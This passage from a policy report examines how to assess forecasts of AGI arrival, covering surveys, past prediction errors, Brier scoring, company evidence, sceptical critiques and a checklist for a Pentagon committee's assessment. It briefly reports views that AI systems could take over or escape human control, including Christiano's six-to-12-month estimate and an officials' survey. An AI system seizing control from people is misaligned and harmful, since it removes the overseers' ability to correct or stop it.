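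Expert surveys have a similar problem. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For automating every occupation, it was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

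But people can sometimes forecast well from a steady trend that they cannot fully explain. The introduction to Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) credits him with predicting the solar and battery revolutions long before most people understood them. Naam is also sceptical about runaway AI progress, so forecasting from trends does not commit anyone to predicting that AGI will arrive early.

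The objection that nobody understands intelligence gives no better grounds for ruling out AGI in 2028 than for promising it. It supports forecasting wide ranges of dates and revising them often, and it is a strong reason to avoid any plan that works only if AGI arrives in a particular year.

### Errors in both directions

Many early predictions were much too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would do any human work within 20 years. In the same year I. J. Good, who originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought people would probably build an "ultraintelligent" machine before 2000. Hans Moravec, a robotics pioneer, wrote in 1988 that he expected humanlike computers by around 2010. The archive leaves out successful predictions, so it cannot show how often predictions fail.

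Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made a more systematic attempt in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Predicting a date 20 years away lets a forecaster attract interest without risking embarrassment. Experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and those that had already failed.

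Later surveys fit this pattern less well. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines that could do every task in about 45 years, while those surveyed in 2023 expected them in 24. If researchers always said "20 years", their estimate would not have fallen like this, though excitement about ChatGPT may explain some of the drop.

Famous people have continued to predict AI advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five predictions settled as of September 2026, four of which were too early. Those four include Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about careful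 forecasters.

Careful forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress. Todd is not neutral, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but when he scored his own forecasts, he found that his two clear misses were both underestimates.

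The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at only 7%.

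Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days, or 5.6 months, and reach two working weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028. METR has since measured a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach 80 hours in about May 2027.

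The best small-scale record comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with what happened.

| Question | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
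| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents predicted only about half the revenue, even though half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030.

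Simon, Moravec and Hinton were too early in expecting machines to replace people in whole jobs. The forecasts that proved too slow mostly concerned test scores, mathematics and sales. This pattern has exceptions, such as the software test in the table. An assessor should probably expect AI to pass tests sooner than forecasters predict and to replace workers later, rather than shift every forecast in the same direction.

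### Where arrival forecasts stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow its reasoning. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Dividing 21 and 33 months by 0.65 moves the transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, which would bring the transition forward to between August 2027 and December 2028.

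The group's own forecasts also moved earlier during 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that stage a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

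It is good to revise forecasts, but three revisions toward earlier dates within a year are a mild sign of bias. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next quarter should choose it now. Three revisions are too few to prove bias, though, and in 2025 the group had changed its forecasts to later dates.

Lifland and colleagues supported the November forecast with several simple extrapolations that put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These similar dates are weaker support for the forecast than they appear, because the methods use overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic, and an error in that evidence would affect most of them.

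Others changed their minds in the same month. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

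| Forecaster | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in Grace's survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2047 |
| American national security specialists | Spring and summer 2026 | Human-level AI in all domains | Even chance by 2032 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
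| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The forecasts are for different events, so an official should not average their dates. The largest gap in the table may be due as much to the forecasts being made three years apart as to disagreement between the forecasters.

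Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic is moving faster but disputes what this implies. METR studied the automation of AI research, but people who expect AGI later usually doubt the next step, from AI that is excellent at AI research to AI that is excellent at everything. That step may require data from other fields, which could take a long time to collect. METR's findings are no reason for these sceptics to change their minds about that step.

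### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast that gives a probability:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)<sup>2</sup>

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.81, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. If it does not happen, the first scores 0.01 and the second again scores 0.25. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question, so a skilled forecaster should do better than that on average.

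In the 2025 survey, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, so on these questions the group did slightly worse than someone who always said 50%.

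If OpenAI had not changed its weapons rating, that score would have been 0.09 and the average 0.12, which would have made the forecasters look quite skilful. With only three questions, one company's decision determines whether they appear competent.

Forecasts of AGI can be scored against only one event, its arrival. If an analyst gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and it does, the forecast gets a poor score of 0.81. The 10% estimate may still have been right, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and nobody can repeat the period to check. Asking separately about 2027, 2028 and 2029 does not help much, because the same arrival settles all three questions.

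Disputes about measurement also make forecasts hard to score. In August, Kokotajlo's model put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues infer a speed-up of about that size from METR's report, which would give the forecast a very poor score of more than 0.92. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3-fold. If the true speed-up from AI was 1.6-fold, the same forecast would score less than 0.002, which is nearly perfect.

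Short-term questions with clear rules for settling them are useful because forecasters can be tested on many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when a model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Models had reached three hours by April 2026, and Todd thinks they are on track for about six hours by the end of the year. If he is right, they could reach eight hours in early 2027, sooner than all three groups' median forecasts.

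People who answer such questions well will not necessarily be right about AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected them later, though the first group tended to predict higher test scores. The most useful questions are therefore ones on which the two groups give very different probabilities, such as whether expert reviewers will, by the end of 2027, accept a research paper that an AI agent wrote alone.

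### Evidence from interested companies

Companies that sell AI also supply much of the evidence about how fast it is improving. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, researchers dispute both the scientific standing of claims about AGI and the motives behind them. Bender thinks "artificial intelligence" was always a marketing term, which its inventors used to appeal to a funding body.

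A company raising money benefits if people believe AGI is close, but one that fears regulation may prefer to seem harmless. Forecasters in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report more dangerous models, but they overestimated this effect. An official therefore cannot simply assume that every company exaggerates and reduce its figures.

A better approach is to ask what else would be true if the claim were right. In an informal poll, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 12 times faster at their work. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

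OpenAI asked its staff almost that question. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its people to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 times in researchers' work, which would make overall progress only about 10–12% faster.

The comparison is not quite fair to Anthropic, because OpenAI's question measures the gain over GPT-5.2, a strong model from December 2025, whereas Anthropic's poll may measure the gain over working without AI. Tadepalli also thinks the true effect is higher than OpenAI's answers imply. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is large enough to show how much the answers depend on the question's wording.

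He suggests faster growth in computing power for experiments as another explanation for Anthropic's progress, since it makes sense to give researchers more of it if they become more productive. In a model he cites, doubling the growth rate of that computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a major cause, which leaves this possibility open. The government could settle much of the dispute by obtaining separate figures for the computing power used in experiments.

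Assessors can also rerun their forecast without the evidence that only companies can check, to see how much the dates change. In response to METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo moved his even-odds date for the superhuman researcher from the end of 2028 to some time in 2027, although most of the report's best evidence was redacted. The Steering Committee should tell Congress how far its own dates depend on such evidence.

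### Attention to present uses and harms

In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and left out the harm companies were already doing. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

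Some people who want a stronger military make a similar complaint. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* sets out rival views of the Steering Committee. One is that AGI is a "mythical finish line" and that the Pentagon should put today's AI to use faster, while China concentrates on factories and robots.

The assessment itself diverts few resources from either cause. If the Steering Committee's 13 members meet for six to eight hours, it takes about 80 to 100 hours of senior officials' time.

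Diverting specialists is a more serious concern, because the few people who can test a frontier model could instead be checking whether a system now in use treats people fairly. A committee that borrows two testers from the Pentagon's understaffed responsible-AI office may do real harm there, even though the move would have little effect on the budget.

Some AGI preparation, such as protecting hospitals from hackers, also helps with present problems. But a typical AGI plan would not raise the pay of people who label training data or compensate artists whose pictures a company copied. A minister who cares about those harms must fund separate work on them. The assessment should also list the staff it took from existing jobs.

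### Whether social change sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most influential version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as a separate species or an independent superintelligence. Their claim that AGI is not a milestone is part of the same view.

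*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) applies it to medicine. Optimists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics reply that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics have found the right bottleneck but should go on to ask whether drug testing can become faster and more efficient.

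They also take recursive improvement seriously enough to have founded a research organisation, STABL, to try to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. The critics plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They therefore want part of what an assessment provides. They would also measure how quickly hospitals, courts and companies can change, and put more money into helping society withstand shocks.

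The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao is more pessimistic about AI's economic value. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he wrote in the Chinese policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that huge investment in AI had produced few efficiency gains outside information technology, especially in America. He cited the UN's trade and development agency, which found the gains concentrated among data-centre operators and software developers.

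Jiang gives two reasons. The first is named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can put into words. Jiang argues that AI handles only explicit, repetitive tasks such as editing documents, and cannot acquire the unspoken knowledge of a skilled factory worker. The second is that a few large companies decide what to automate, and they prefer replacing and monitoring workers to giving them better tools. He recommends open-source models, public computing power, and design that starts from workers' needs.

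His description of current AI is out of date, since a system that proves new theorems is not limited to repetitive tasks. Neural networks also learn many things that nobody can state as rules, such as how to recognise a face. He is more convincing about physical work, where robots can still do only a limited range of tasks.

Weak productivity figures are poor evidence about the long run. The first commercial power stations in America opened in 1882, but factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged them around electric motors. Even accurate productivity figures from 1900 would have led an economist to underestimate electricity's later effect.

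Recent events give some support to both sides. Most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers are evidently adopting AI faster than expected.

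The argument about slow social change is weakest where few people have to cooperate. An AI laboratory can start using a new model on the day it is ready, so AI research may speed up long before hospitals or ministries do. Criminals can also adopt new tools without going through a procurement process. An assessment should therefore give separate forecasts for what AI can do, how soon hostile users could exploit it, and how soon most organisations will have adopted it.

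### Unproven threats in defence planning

Defenders of assessments reply that armed forces always plan for threats that may never appear. American officers began planning for a war with Japan in the early twentieth century, decades before the attack on Pearl Harbor. They also planned for a war with Britain that never came. Both plans mainly required the time of the officers who wrote them, and people don't now regard the unused one as a scandal.

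*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of serving and former officials put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. Their opinions are weak evidence that the danger is real, but a 10% chance would be more than enough to justify writing a plan.

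Defence planning also shows how acting on uncertain evidence can go wrong. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded the following March, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. Defence planners often have to act on unproven threats, but this action was enormously expensive and irreversible. American overestimates of Soviet missiles had also led to costly decisions four decades earlier.

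The size of the response therefore matters a great deal. Take an illustrative loss of $1 trillion. A study that costs $10 million and leads to better decisions might reduce the loss by 1%, or $10 billion. It is worth doing if the chance of the loss is above

$10 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.1%

A crash programme that costs $200 billion and would halve the loss, saving $500 billion, needs a chance above

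$200 billion ÷ $500 billion = 40%

Almost anyone who takes AGI seriously will accept the first figure. Few national security specialists would agree on the second, and the chance would have to be higher still to justify a programme that made rivals race. The defence-planning argument supports studies, exercises and a testing team. A government needs direct evidence to justify a Manhattan Project: that AGI is near, that a rival is close to it, and that the programme would make the country safer.

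### A checklist for a published assessment

A reader without a security clearance could judge the Steering Committee's report, or any similar assessment, by asking five questions.

1. **Does it state probabilities?** "AGI may emerge in the medium term" can never be wrong. "A 30% chance by the end of 2029, under the definition on page 2" can be scored, at least in principle. If members disagreed, the report should give the range of their estimates.

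2. **Does it make dated predictions that will soon be settled?** At least 20 would be reasonable, covering chips, rivals, test results and adoption, with the rule for settling each one. For example, the committee might give a 60% chance that a Chinese open-weight model will take over a specified test network, unaided, by 30 September 2027. If a prediction must stay in the classified annex, the committee could give it to Congress in a sealed record and publish the score later.

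3. **Can readers trace the evidence?** Each important claim needs a named source and a date, with a note where the source has a financial interest or has seen evidence that nobody else can check. The committee should also show what happens to its main forecast when it leaves that evidence out. Where secrecy prevents it from naming a source, it can still state whether the evidence is a test, an intercepted document or an expert's opinion.

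4. **Does it name signs that would change its conclusion in either direction?** An assessment that expects AGI soon might lower its estimate if open-ended work showed no improvement over two generations of models. One that expects a long wait might raise its estimate if AI agents began producing research that expert reviewers accept. Triggers set in advance would turn some of these signs into action.

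5. **When will its authors revise it, and who will score it?** Section 1535 keeps the Steering Committee in existence for 11 months after the report. Basumallik and colleagues suggest using that time to update the committee's policies and put its findings into practice, but Congress set no deadline for either. The committee could commit itself to revisions in May and September 2027, and publish its scores on the settled predictions before it closes on 31 December. An outside body should do the scoring, and a permanent office should take over the predictions that are still open.
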